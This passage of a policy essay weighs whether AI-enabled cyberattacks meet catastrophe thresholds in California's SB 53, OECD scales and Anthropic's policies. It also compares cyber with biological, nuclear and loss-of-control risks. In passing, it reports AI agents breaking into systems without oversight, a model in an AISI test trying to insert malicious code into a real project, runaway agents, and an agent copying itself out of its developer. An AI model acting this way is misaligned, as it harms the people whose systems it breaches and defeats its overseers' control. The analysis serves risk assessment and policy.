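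Other choices make the total too low. The list excludes attacks with one direct victim, such as the 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax, which cost $1.4 billion according to The Loop. It also excludes the attack on Jaguar Land Rover, even though it cost £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 other organisations in the company's supply chain. A comparison in dollars also doesn't measure how many people died.

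The record is good evidence that cyberattacks have not yet been as destructive as hurricanes. It is much weaker evidence about what agents could do, since people without capable agents carried out nearly all of the attacks on the list. The insurance market Lloyd's of London has published a scenario in which an attack on the global financial system costs $3.5 trillion over five years, about ten times the total losses in the record. Johansmeyer doubts such figures because they are extrapolated from so little data. That is a fair objection, but the lack of data is an equally good reason to doubt a confident forecast that no attack will be this costly.

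### The same tests for every event

The table below checks the four large losses and six AI incidents against six criteria. The event must have killed or seriously injured more than 50 people, cost more than $1 billion, and been a single incident. An AI system must have contributed materially to it and acted without meaningful human oversight. The event must also have interrupted an essential service such as hospital care, power or payments.

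The first five tests follow California's SB 53, with two differences. Under the law, either deaths or damage is enough, and only damage to property counts, while the table counts any economic loss. The sixth test comes from the British and OECD scales. "No" means only that nobody has established that the event meets the test.

| Event | Over 50 casualties | Over $1 billion | Single incident | AI contribution | AI without oversight | Essential services lost |
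|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| WannaCry, 2017 | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| CrowdStrike outage, 2024 | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Extortion of 17 organisations, 2025 | No | No | Doubtful | Yes | Doubtful | No |
| Espionage with Claude Code, 2025 | No | No | Doubtful | Yes | No | No |
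| Medicare portal, June 2026 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| AISI test, most serious run, July 2026 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Break-ins at over 100 companies, autumn 2026 | No | No | Doubtful | Yes | Doubtful | No |

No event passes the test for deaths and injuries, so none passes all six. The four large losses pass the tests for financial loss, single incident and essential services. The Medicare, Hugging Face and AISI cases pass the tests for single incident, AI contribution and lack of oversight. An event with the consequences of the CrowdStrike outage and the cause of the Medicare break-in would pass every test except deaths and injuries.

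That combination might meet SB 53's threshold if a court counted enough of the loss as damage to property. Each part has happened before, but that doesn't mean they are likely to happen together, because the agents in the 2026 cases were trying to get data or test answers and had no reason to shut anything down.

No AI incident whose losses can be estimated comes close to the $1 billion threshold. The criminal who extorted 17 organisations demanded up to $500,000 from each, so even if all of them had paid the maximum, the total would have been $8.5 million, less than 1% of the threshold.

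NotPetya fails the oversight part of the test only because the test is about AI. Once released, the worm spread from one network to the next without anyone directing it, so software that does damage unsupervised is not new. An AI agent adds the ability to choose targets and change its methods when something blocks it.

The table covers only well-known cases. The database *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) listed 289 reported attacks between January 2023 and 17 November 2026. It classified 25 of them as run by AI on its own, 67 as semi-autonomous, and the other 197 as AI assisting a person. These counts include only attacks that someone noticed and published. *Autonomous AI agent hit Spanish firm with vulnerability scans* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a less famous case, in which an agent got into a company's files and data. Unless the investigation finds something worse, this case belongs with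 the lower rows of the table.

### Thousands of small thefts

The last row of the table is a small example of a case that the scales handle badly. Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026) reports that a security researcher watched a Chinese-speaking hacker break into the websites of more than 100 companies in a couple of weeks. Beinsure's *Cyber hackers use autonomous AI agents to breach over 100 company websites* (2026) adds that the agents attacked more than 1,200 sites and that some successful break-ins cost about $50.

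Suppose a better agent steals $600 from each of two million bank customers, $1.2 billion in total. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) criticizes SB 53's single-incident wording for missing harm that accumulates. The OECD's definition covers a "series of events", partly so that many small incidents can add up to a serious one. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to combine incidents that share a root cause.

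Gomez and colleagues propose a similar rule for AI, which would count incidents within a set period together if they shared a technical cause, a model capability or a context. A shared capability seems too loose a test for deciding what is a catastrophe, although it may be useful for spotting a trend. It would group the attacks of 200 gangs on 200 banks because they used the same model, even if the gangs had no other connection. A stricter rule would count thefts together only if one action could have stopped them all, such as repairing one banking app or shutting down one agent. Under that rule, the two million thefts would count together if a single agent committed them, but the 200 gangs' attacks would not.

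The speed of the thefts also matters. If the $1.2 billion were stolen over a year, in about 5,500 thefts a day, the banks could probably refund customers and carry on. If the same amount were stolen in one weekend, the banks might have to freeze every account, leaving millions of people unable to buy food. Only the weekend thefts would seriously test a country's capacity to cope.

For harms that build up slowly, Gomez and colleagues recommend watching for abnormal changes in the rate of harm, as banks already do with fraud. A bank that normally sees 1,000 thefts a day would investigate if it saw 6,000, long before total losses reached $1 billion.

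### A $2 billion loss restored within a week

Suppose an agent disables a country's card payments. Engineers restore everything within a week, nobody is hurt, and economists estimate the loss at $2 billion. That is twice SB 53's $1 billion floor for property damage, though the loss may not count as property damage. It is also well below the £5 billion threshold for the Cyber Monitoring Centre's top grade.

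Johansmeyer argues that cyber losses have a natural limit because the damage is reversible. After Hurricane Ida, crews had to make repairs in tens of thousands of separate places and had trouble reaching them. Engineers can often undo a cyberattack from a few places, without having to replace the machines.

The first estimate may also be too high because some of the spending may only have been postponed. Someone who couldn't buy a winter coat on Wednesday can buy it the next week, though a restaurant can't recover the meals it didn't sell that day. If $1.2 billion of the $2 billion was only postponed, the lasting loss is $800 million, which is below the floor. The loss would therefore be larger under a law that counts it on the day the system comes back than under one that counts it six months later.

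Restoring the computers doesn't necessarily restore everything else. Gomez and colleagues separate recovery into containing the incident, regaining control of the systems, and returning first the systems and then society to their earlier state. Engineers might finish the technical work in a week, but a small shop that missed its rent and closed would still be closed months later. If a few hundred shops failed, the event would be expensive, but society would recover. If people stopped trusting cards and emptied their bank accounts, repairing the systems in a week would be too late to prevent the wider damage.

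On balance this is a severe incident rather than a catastrophe, even though it passes the $1 billion threshold, because the country coped. It restored payments within a week, and nobody died. The judgement would be harder if the outage had lasted a month, because households and shops would have run out of cash at different times, the poorest first.

### Deaths from delayed hospital care

A disaster's death toll is usually a count of bodies, but the forty deaths in the hospital attack are a statistical estimate.

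Suppose the twelve hospitals normally have 400 deaths in nine days, and have 440 during the outage. The best estimate is that the attack caused 40 deaths. But the number of deaths varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about

√400 = 20

so even without an attack, the hospitals would see 440 or more deaths in roughly one nine-day period in forty. A reasonable range for the number of deaths the attack caused is from about zero to about 80. SB 53's line of 50 is near the middle of that range, and no amount of arithmetic on these figures could show which side of it the attack falls on. Investigators would have to go through individual records to find, for example, a stroke patient whose ambulance arrived too late for treatment.

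The death toll also depends on when it is counted. If a hospital postpones a patient's cancer scan by two months, the patient may die three years later, long after a developer's 15-day deadline for reporting an incident.

These deaths should be included even though they are hard to count. A court can accept a statistical estimate, and a law could specify how certain it has to be. Even a requirement that the attack *probably* caused more than 50 deaths would exclude the case above. If a real possibility were enough, the law would cover that case but also many outages that killed nobody. A standard in between might be sensible for reporting, where a mistake leads to a few days' paperwork.

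Under Quarantelli's distinction, the attack was a disaster for the region rather than a catastrophe, however many people it killed. Help was still available, because patients reached working hospitals an hour away.

### Near misses

In AISI's July 2026 test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into a real software project, and a maintainer rejected it. Nothing that followed would count as a catastrophe under any of the scales. The OECD classifies a near miss as a hazard, meaning an event that could plausibly have led to an incident.

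That label can mislead readers who take "hazard" to mean minor. *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report*, an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, applies the same label to Anthropic's disclosure of an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5. (An AI system wrote the entry's explanation, which doesn't represent the OECD's official views.) The OECD has a separate term, "serious AI hazard", for events that could have led to deaths or a disaster.

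How worrying a near miss is depends mainly on what prevented the harm. Imagine two agents that each try to send a destructive update to every hospital that uses a certain supplier. An automatic check stops the first. The supplier has tested that check on 500 other bad updates, and it caught them all. An engineer stops the second because she happens to look at her screen on a Sunday, which she does about one Sunday in ten. Neither attempt harms a hospital, but if the second were repeated on other Sundays, about nine in ten attempts would succeed.

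Gomez and colleagues tested their own reporting criteria on ten incidents, including a flaw that exposed the database of a platform for AI agents. They rated the actual harm two or three out of five and the potential harm four or five. Their near-miss rule produced an alert that a rule based on actual harm would not have produced. The World Health Organization goes further for a few diseases. A country must report any case of smallpox, even if nobody has died of it.

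SB 53 makes much less use of near misses. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and governor an anonymised yearly summary of critical safety incidents, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Both developers and members of the public will be able to report these incidents. But few near misses count as critical safety incidents, so the summary will leave most of them out and mainly list harms. Legislators who want to know how often agents nearly cause a catastrophe will need another source.

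### A fixed line or a test of coping

The argument for a fixed number is strongest before an incident happens. A developer can't know which towns have spare generators or whether a distant hospital has practised working on paper, but it can assess whether its model could contribute to more than 50 casualties. A number is also harder to manipulate than a judgement about whether a society coped. The officials who make that judgement may be the ones who failed to prepare the society, which would give them a reason to say it coped.

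Insurers want a fixed threshold for similar reasons. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Category Three Cyber Hurricane* suggests that an insurance policy could exclude Category 5 events, which customers would understand more easily than pages of legal wording. A government that promised to cover the excluded losses could use the same grade to decide when to pay. If payment depended instead on whether society had coped, legal disputes might delay it until after the victims had gone bankrupt.

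A fixed dollar threshold puts equal losses in the same class even when their effects are very different. A $1 billion loss is half a year's output for an island with a $2 billion economy, but about 1/30,000 of a year's output for a country with a $30 trillion economy. The island might need foreign aid to keep its hospitals open, while most people in the larger country would never notice the loss.

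Defining a catastrophe by whether a region can cope also draws attention to preparation, which people can change. If a region keeps paper forms, trained staff and spare beds, an attack that would otherwise have been a catastrophe causes a couple of weeks of serious disruption instead. A casualty count can show that fewer people died, but not how close the region came to running out of beds.

That strength becomes a problem when judging a developer's conduct. Suppose the same agent attacks two regions in the same way, and only the region that has practised working without computers copes. The developer's model was equally dangerous in both places, and it would be strange for the developer's duties to depend on how well a hospital manager had planned.

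A law could narrow the gap by using DORA's measures with higher values. DORA has several modest thresholds, whereas SB 53 has two large ones. According to Gomez and colleagues, DORA's thresholds include more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected, more than 24 hours of disruption, two or more EU countries involved, and costs above €100,000. The percentage of users adjusts for size, and the length of an outage roughly measures recovery. The current values are far too low to define a catastrophe because they are meant to identify incidents that regulators should hear about.

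It is probably better to use each test for a different purpose. A fixed number should determine which risks a developer has to assess and when an investigation must start, because people need to know those rules in advance. Investigators should then find out whether the victims could still get help, and call the event a catastrophe only if the victims could not. By that standard, the attack on the twelve hospitals was not a catastrophe, because other hospitals took the patients. The same actions by the agent could have caused one if the other hospitals had been running the same software.

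## How cyber compares with other catastrophic risks

If a cyberattack hit twelve hospitals, ambulances could take their patients to others an hour away. In a severe pandemic those other hospitals would be full too, which is one reason to rank cyberattacks below biological weapons. Other differences favour the opposite ranking. Anthropic treats cyber as a catastrophic risk in some documents and leaves it out of others.

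### Five risks side by side

The table compares cyberattacks with biological and chemical weapons, nuclear weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. The last two columns are based mostly on argument, because neither loss of control nor automated research has yet caused a disaster.

| | Cyber | Biological and chemical | Nuclear | Loss of control | Automated AI research |
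|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct deaths | Few so far | Millions in a pandemic, far fewer from chemicals | Tens of thousands or more from one bomb | None so far, no clear upper limit | None |
| Reversibility | Often good | Poor once a disease spreads | Very poor | Good only if people can stop every copy | Poor, since discoveries spread |
| Physical barriers | Few | Materials, equipment, laboratory skill | Uranium or plutonium | Computing hardware | Very large amounts of computing |
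| Speed | Minutes to weeks | Minutes for chemicals, weeks for disease | Minutes | Unknown | Months or years |
| Capable actors | Many | Few for a pandemic weapon | Nine states | Anyone running a capable enough agent | A few companies |
| Attribution | Often slow | Often slow | Quick for a missile | Depends on records | Fairly easy |
| Help to defenders | Large | Moderate | Small | Moderate | Moderate |

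The clearest difference is the number of deaths. Nobody has established that a cyberattack killed more than 50 people, whereas the Hiroshima bomb killed at least 70,000. The World Health Organization estimates that COVID-19 led to about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. Chemical weapons kill far fewer people than pandemics because their effects don't spread from person to person. When the Aum Shinrikyo cult released a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway in 1995, 13 people died, even though the cult had money and trained chemists.

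Cyberattacks are much more likely, however. *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the report Anthropic published in August 2026, relays Anthropic's odds for a new biological weapon much worse than COVID-19. Anthropic gives each group that might want such a weapon a 1 to 10% chance of making a serious attempt. It gives each attempt a 1 to 10% chance of success, and a finished weapon a 5 to 20% chance per decade of being released, deliberately or by accident. Multiplied, these give each group between a 1 in 200,000 and a 1 in 500 chance. With ten such groups, the range would be 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which matches the totals Mowshowitz quotes. He thinks the odds are too low, partly because large states would try more often if they expected to succeed.

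Average losses alone don't show whether biological weapons or cyber should rank higher. Suppose COVID-19 cost the world $20 trillion and the new biological weapon would do ten times as much damage. At those odds, the expected loss is between $1 billion and $400 billion a year. Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a model like Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year to the harm from cybercrime, which is within that range. Their figure covers only the harm that AI adds, while the biological figure is a total. The case for ranking biological weapons higher therefore depends on giving extra weight to the worst outcomes. A good reason to do so is that a country can absorb a steady loss more easily than the sudden deaths of millions of people.

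Physical barriers help defenders more in biology than in cyber. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 concludes that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. That person would still have to get the materials and handle them safely. In cyber, an agent that can write an exploit can usually run it too, so better hacking skills lead to harm in fewer steps.

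The number of capable attackers is also growing. In a threat intelligence report covering December 2025 to August 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that attackers with AI can work faster and against more of a victim's systems, with fewer resources. Its separate study of 832 banned accounts found that high-risk attackers are getting harder to tell from low-risk ones, because AI can link many parts of an attack together. That also makes attribution harder, since investigators can learn less about attackers from the skill of their work. But biological attacks aren't much easier to attribute. The FBI took almost seven years to name the scientist it held responsible for the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people.

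A nuclear missile can cross the world in about half an hour. A disease usually takes weeks to spread widely, which gives governments more time to respond but also lets it travel before anyone notices. The speed of automated AI research is the hardest to judge. According to Mowshowitz, the version that most worries Anthropic would bring as much progress in a year as a thousandfold to ten-billionfold increase in the effective computing power behind AI. A range that wide mostly shows how little is known about the speed. The harm would also be indirect, coming from what people or AI systems did with the new abilities.

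Of the dangerous AI abilities, hacking is probably the most useful to defenders. Anthropic lets all users of Claude Fable 5.1, the general-release version of Mythos 5.1, search source code for vulnerabilities, because people who fix software need to do that too. Biologists can use AI to design vaccines, but vaccines take months to test and manufacture, whereas a software company can release a fix the same day.

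### Where Anthropic puts cyber

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has four thresholds, none of them for cyber. Two cover chemical and biological weapons, one for known types and one for new types that could do as much harm as COVID-19 or more. The third covers misaligned AI systems (roughly, systems that act on aims their developers would reject) in settings where they could do great damage. The fourth covers automated research and development.

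The August Risk Report, which applies the policy, has no cyber chapter or cyber rating either. But *Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), a June proposal addressed mainly to the US government, lists offensive cyber operations as one of four catastrophic risks, alongside biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. Anthropic chose these four because it considers the potential harm severe, hard to reverse and plausible in the near term. The proposal would require large developers to publish an overall assessment of each risk at least every six months, a requirement that Anthropic's August report would not have met.

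OpenAI's policy and the EU's Code of Practice both include cyber. Anthropic's policy does not, though its 2024 version noted that cyber operations "require significant investigation", according to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*. The February 2026 rewrite dropped cyber operations.

None of these documents explains why. Anthropic gives two general reasons for keeping its list short. First, its policy uses "catastrophic" to mean the most severe harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Second, its February *Risk Report* (2026) argues that close attention to a few risks will produce better safeguards than thin attention to many.

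The February report also lists the criteria for choosing those few, and cyber does fairly well on them:

- **Likely and damaging.** Cyberattacks are very likely. One attack usually does much less damage than a pandemic.
- **A clear role for AI.** By late 2026 this is hard to dispute, since OpenAI's models have broken into AISI's best-defended test network unaided.
- **History.** Anthropic gives lower priority to attacks that have been rare or less damaging, unless it has reason to expect AI to change the pattern. Cyberattacks have been less damaging, but biological attacks have been far rarer.
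- **Warning and spillover.** Anthropic gives more weight to threats that are hard to spot early, and to work that helps with other threats. Small cyberattacks provide plenty of warning. Better security would also help to protect the models themselves.

The strict meaning of "catastrophic" is therefore the more likely explanation, and it removes much of the apparent contradiction. The June proposal recommends a definition in line with California's SB 53, whose threshold of 51 casualties a cyberattack could reach, while the policy reserves the word for threats to whole societies. Even so, the August report gives Anthropic's ratings for four risks but not for cyber risk, which Anthropic had asked governments to regulate two months earlier.

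Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote for SB 53, does cover cyber offence and sorts models' abilities into tiers. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, recounts how Anthropic withheld Mythos-class models from general release because of their hacking skill until it had suitable safeguards. No threshold in the policy required this delay. OpenAI was slowing Astra's release in August for a similar reason, so the two companies' actions were more alike than their policies.

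Mowshowitz finds the omission "odd, even now", granting that there is an argument that cyber is "insufficiently catastrophic on its own" but insisting that a developer has to deal with it in practice. In an earlier post, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz asked for a better explanation of why cyber was irrelevant or how the sabotage chapter already covered it. Mowshowitz also proposed a section called "Risks Not Considered", in which Anthropic would account for every risk that another major developer tracks and it does not, with only a sentence or two needed for some.

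That request seems modest and sensible. The same post raises the possibility that Anthropic removed cyber because its models would cross any threshold the company set. There is no direct evidence for this, and Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos counts against it. A company trying to avoid inconvenient limits would be very unlikely to impose one that its policy didn't require.

Cyber still changed the August report's conclusions. Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", mainly because of the AISI test in which Mythos 5 acted against real people and organisations. According to the commentary, Anthropic raised the rating even though it thought its formal arguments probably still supported "very low". The misalignment rating covers an agent that attacks on its own initiative. If a criminal gang used a Claude model to shut down the twelve hospitals, the attack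 would not fit any of the report's four categories.

### Testing the case against cyber

The argument that cyberattacks aren't a catastrophic risk in their own right has three premises: they kill few people directly, their victims can restore the damaged systems, and the abilities that help attackers also help defenders. Each premise is partly true, to a degree that depends on the target.

**Deaths.** In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 customers in Ukraine. Engineers restored power by hand at the substations within about six hours, and no deaths were reported. During the winter storm of February 2021, millions of Texans lost power, many for days, and the state counted 246 deaths from the storm. A cyberattack that caused a similar outage in similar cold could easily pass SB 53's threshold for deaths, but the first two years of COVID-19 were about 60,000 times as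 deadly.

An attack on a water system could be worse, because people may drink the water before anyone notices a problem. In 1993 a parasite got through one of Milwaukee's treatment plants, made about 400,000 people ill and killed dozens. No hacker was involved, but the case shows how much harm a treatment failure can do. An attacker would have to keep staff from noticing for days, which routine laboratory samples make difficult.

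The premise is weakest for hospitals. A London hospital trust has linked one patient's death partly to a delayed blood test after the Synnovis attack. If an attack on twelve hospitals caused forty deaths, an attack on 1,200 would cause 4,000 at the same rate. The real figure would probably be higher, because patients would have no working hospital within an hour's drive. That would meet OpenAI's threshold of "thousands" but fall far short of Bostrom and Ćirković's ten million.

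A break-in at a nuclear command centre could lead to more deaths than any other cyberattack. In November 1979, a training exercise got into the live system at the US air defence headquarters, and its screens showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars, which showed no missiles. If a cyberattack caused a similar false alarm and started a war, missiles would cause the deaths, so saying that the cyberattack caused "few direct deaths" would be literally true but misleading.

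**Recovery.** The Ukrainian engineers could restore power quickly because the equipment still worked. But software can also wreck machines. Stuxnet, a worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 uranium centrifuges in Iran around 2009. If an attack on a power grid ruined its largest transformers, replacements could take more than a year to arrive, because manufacturers build them to order. Services also depend on one another. Water companies need electricity for their pumps, hospitals need water, and the engineers who repair all three need working phones. Losing all of these services for a week might be intolerable, even if people could manage a week without one of them.

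Backups cannot undo some of the harm from cyberattacks, such as a patient's death or the theft of a secret. The premise that cyber damage is reversible is strongest for the most common attacks so far, those on office computers and payment systems, and applies much less to the attacks that would be worst.

**Defenders.** Slow patching can outweigh the help that defenders get from AI. Suppose that attackers once took 60 days to turn a newly published repair into an exploit, and that an electricity company took 90 days to install the repair. It was exposed for 30 days. With AI, attackers need two days and the company, working twice as fast as before, needs 45. It is now exposed for 43 days, even though AI has helped it a great deal. (The numbers are invented.)

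The benefit to defenders may therefore reduce the total harm from cybercrime while leaving the targets that matter most for a catastrophe no safer.

The argument refutes the claim that a cyberattack alone could kill millions, but it doesn't justify leaving cyber out of a definition that sets the minimum at fifty deaths, or even a few thousand.

### Cyberattacks that lead to something worse

Even if that conclusion is right, cyberattacks may still matter mainly because of what they make possible. A cyberattack can give malicious actors access to a dangerous model, help an AI agent escape, or start a war between countries that misinterpret it.

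A thief who copies a model's weights escapes the developer's safeguards, so every defence against biological misuse depends partly on cyber security. Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt protection roughly at RAND's Security Level 4 for models that could help develop new biological weapons. RAND, a research organisation, designed that level to withstand most standard operations by the most capable state hackers. Anthropic's current protections are weaker. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* explains that they are meant to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states with new chains of zero-days. Anthropic says that no frontier developer has reached the recommended standard.

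Theft may become more tempting as developers restrict legitimate access to their models. Stricter identity checks and longer records of customers' requests are good safeguards, but they also make a stolen copy, which has neither, relatively more valuable. Attackers can sometimes use a model without stealing its weights. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and got a key to several models, including Mythos Preview, which remained reachable for about two weeks. They took no weights, and Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of finding out.

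Anthropic's June proposal would require a report whenever someone steals a covered model's weights, even if nobody has been hurt. This rule suits the danger much better than SB 53's, because the harm may come years after the theft, and by then an investigator may be unable to connect the two.

An agent trying to escape also needs hacking skill. Anthropic's February report describes an AI system copying itself out of the company as one route to disaster, and AI systems inserting or exploiting security flaws as another way to make disaster more likely. A model that could not get past security controls would be much less worrying in this respect, whatever its goals.

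Conflict is the route that a developer can control least. During a military crisis, a country might find an intruder in the network that warns it of missile launches. The intruder might be a foreign spy copying files, or an AI agent looking for data for an unrelated task, as in the Medicare break-in. But the same access would let an enemy disable the network before an attack. A government that feared a missile strike might have half an hour to work out who was there and why.

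Anthropic has a way of weighing such indirect risks. If AI systems raise the chance of a global catastrophe by 50%, its February report reasons, the added harm is about half the expected harm of the catastrophe itself. The same approach works for theft. Take a yearly chance of 0.2% that a biological weapon kills ten million people, and suppose that a stolen model would raise it by half, to 0.3%. If AI hackers increase the yearly chance of a theft from 2% to 10%, the added risk is

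(10% − 2%) × 0.1% = 0.008%

or about 1 in 12,500 a year, which comes to 800 expected deaths. Suppose AI also adds five percentage points to the yearly chance of a blackout that kills 1,000 people. That is 50 expected deaths, so theft looks sixteen times as bad. But if the stolen model would raise the biological risk by only 2% instead of 50%, theft accounts for 32 expected deaths and the blackout is worse. Nobody has measured how much a stolen model would help, so the claim that cyber matters "chiefly" as a means is a guess about that number.

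Even if the claim is right, it doesn't justify leaving cyber off a list of catastrophic risks, because cyber could qualify for what it might lead to. Anthropic already counts two other risks mainly for that reason. Its June proposal lists automated AI research, which kills nobody directly either, because it could "accelerate or amplify" the other three risks. The policy's threshold for misaligned systems concerns sabotage that raises the odds of a later catastrophe.

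Treating cyber only as a means to other catastrophes would also distort spending. A government that took this view would protect AI laboratories and nuclear command centres but would have little reason to buy backup generators for hospitals.

### Counting each event once

The harm from a cyberattack that leads to another catastrophe can easily be counted twice. If a thief steals an AI model and uses it to make a pathogen that kills 100,000 people, a cyber team and a biology team could each report those deaths, for a combined total of 200,000.

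The simplest solution is to classify an event by what did the damage, and to record separately who or what decided on it and which steps made it possible.

| Event | Who or what decided | Enabling step | What did the damage | Count as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gang has its agent shut down hospitals | The gang | None needed | Loss of computer systems | Cyber |
| An escaped agent shuts down hospitals | The agent | Escape from control | Loss of computer systems | Cyber |
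| Thieves use a stolen model to make a pathogen | The thieves | Theft of weights | Disease | Biological |
| A break-in at a warning centre leads to war | A government | Break-in | Nuclear weapons | Nuclear |

Under this rule, loss of control is a cause, so an escaped agent's attack on hospitals adds to the cyber total. A second tally, organised by cause, would put the same event under loss of control. Both tallies are useful, but adding them together would count the event twice. The rule is harder to apply when an agent that nobody can shut down keeps the hospitals offline for months. The damage still comes from the lost systems, but the incident may have become a catastrophe because nobody could stop the agent. It is better to record both facts than to choose between them.

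Verma and Tkeshelashvili warn that misuse and loss of control could also occur together. If a gang's agent goes far beyond its instructions, the attack counts under both causes in the second tally but is still one event.

Forecasts need the same care. Suppose the yearly chance of a cyber catastrophe is 1%, the chance of a catastrophe caused by loss of control is 0.6%, and 0.4% belongs to events that are both. The chance of at least one is

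1% + 0.6% − 0.4% = 1.2%

and not 1.6%. The overlap matters more as agents take on more of the work of hacking. If nearly every cyber catastrophe came from an escaped agent, the two risks would be almost the same risk under two names.

Defences are an exception, because two of them can each be credited in full with saving the same lives. Better security at the AI company would have prevented the theft, and screening orders for genetic material might have stopped the thieves later, so either alone could have saved all 100,000 people. It makes sense to compare each defence's cost with the full 100,000 lives, but the two together would not have saved 200,000.

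Separate categories can also leave an event out. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's misalignment chapter excludes honest mistakes and sloppy code, and objects that much of the harm from OpenAI's runaway agents was incidental to what they were trying to do. If an agent with permission to update the hospitals' software carelessly wiped their records, a misalignment team could call it an accident and a cyber team could say there was no attack. Neither team would then count the event, even though the patients would be in the same danger as if the records had been wiped in an attack.
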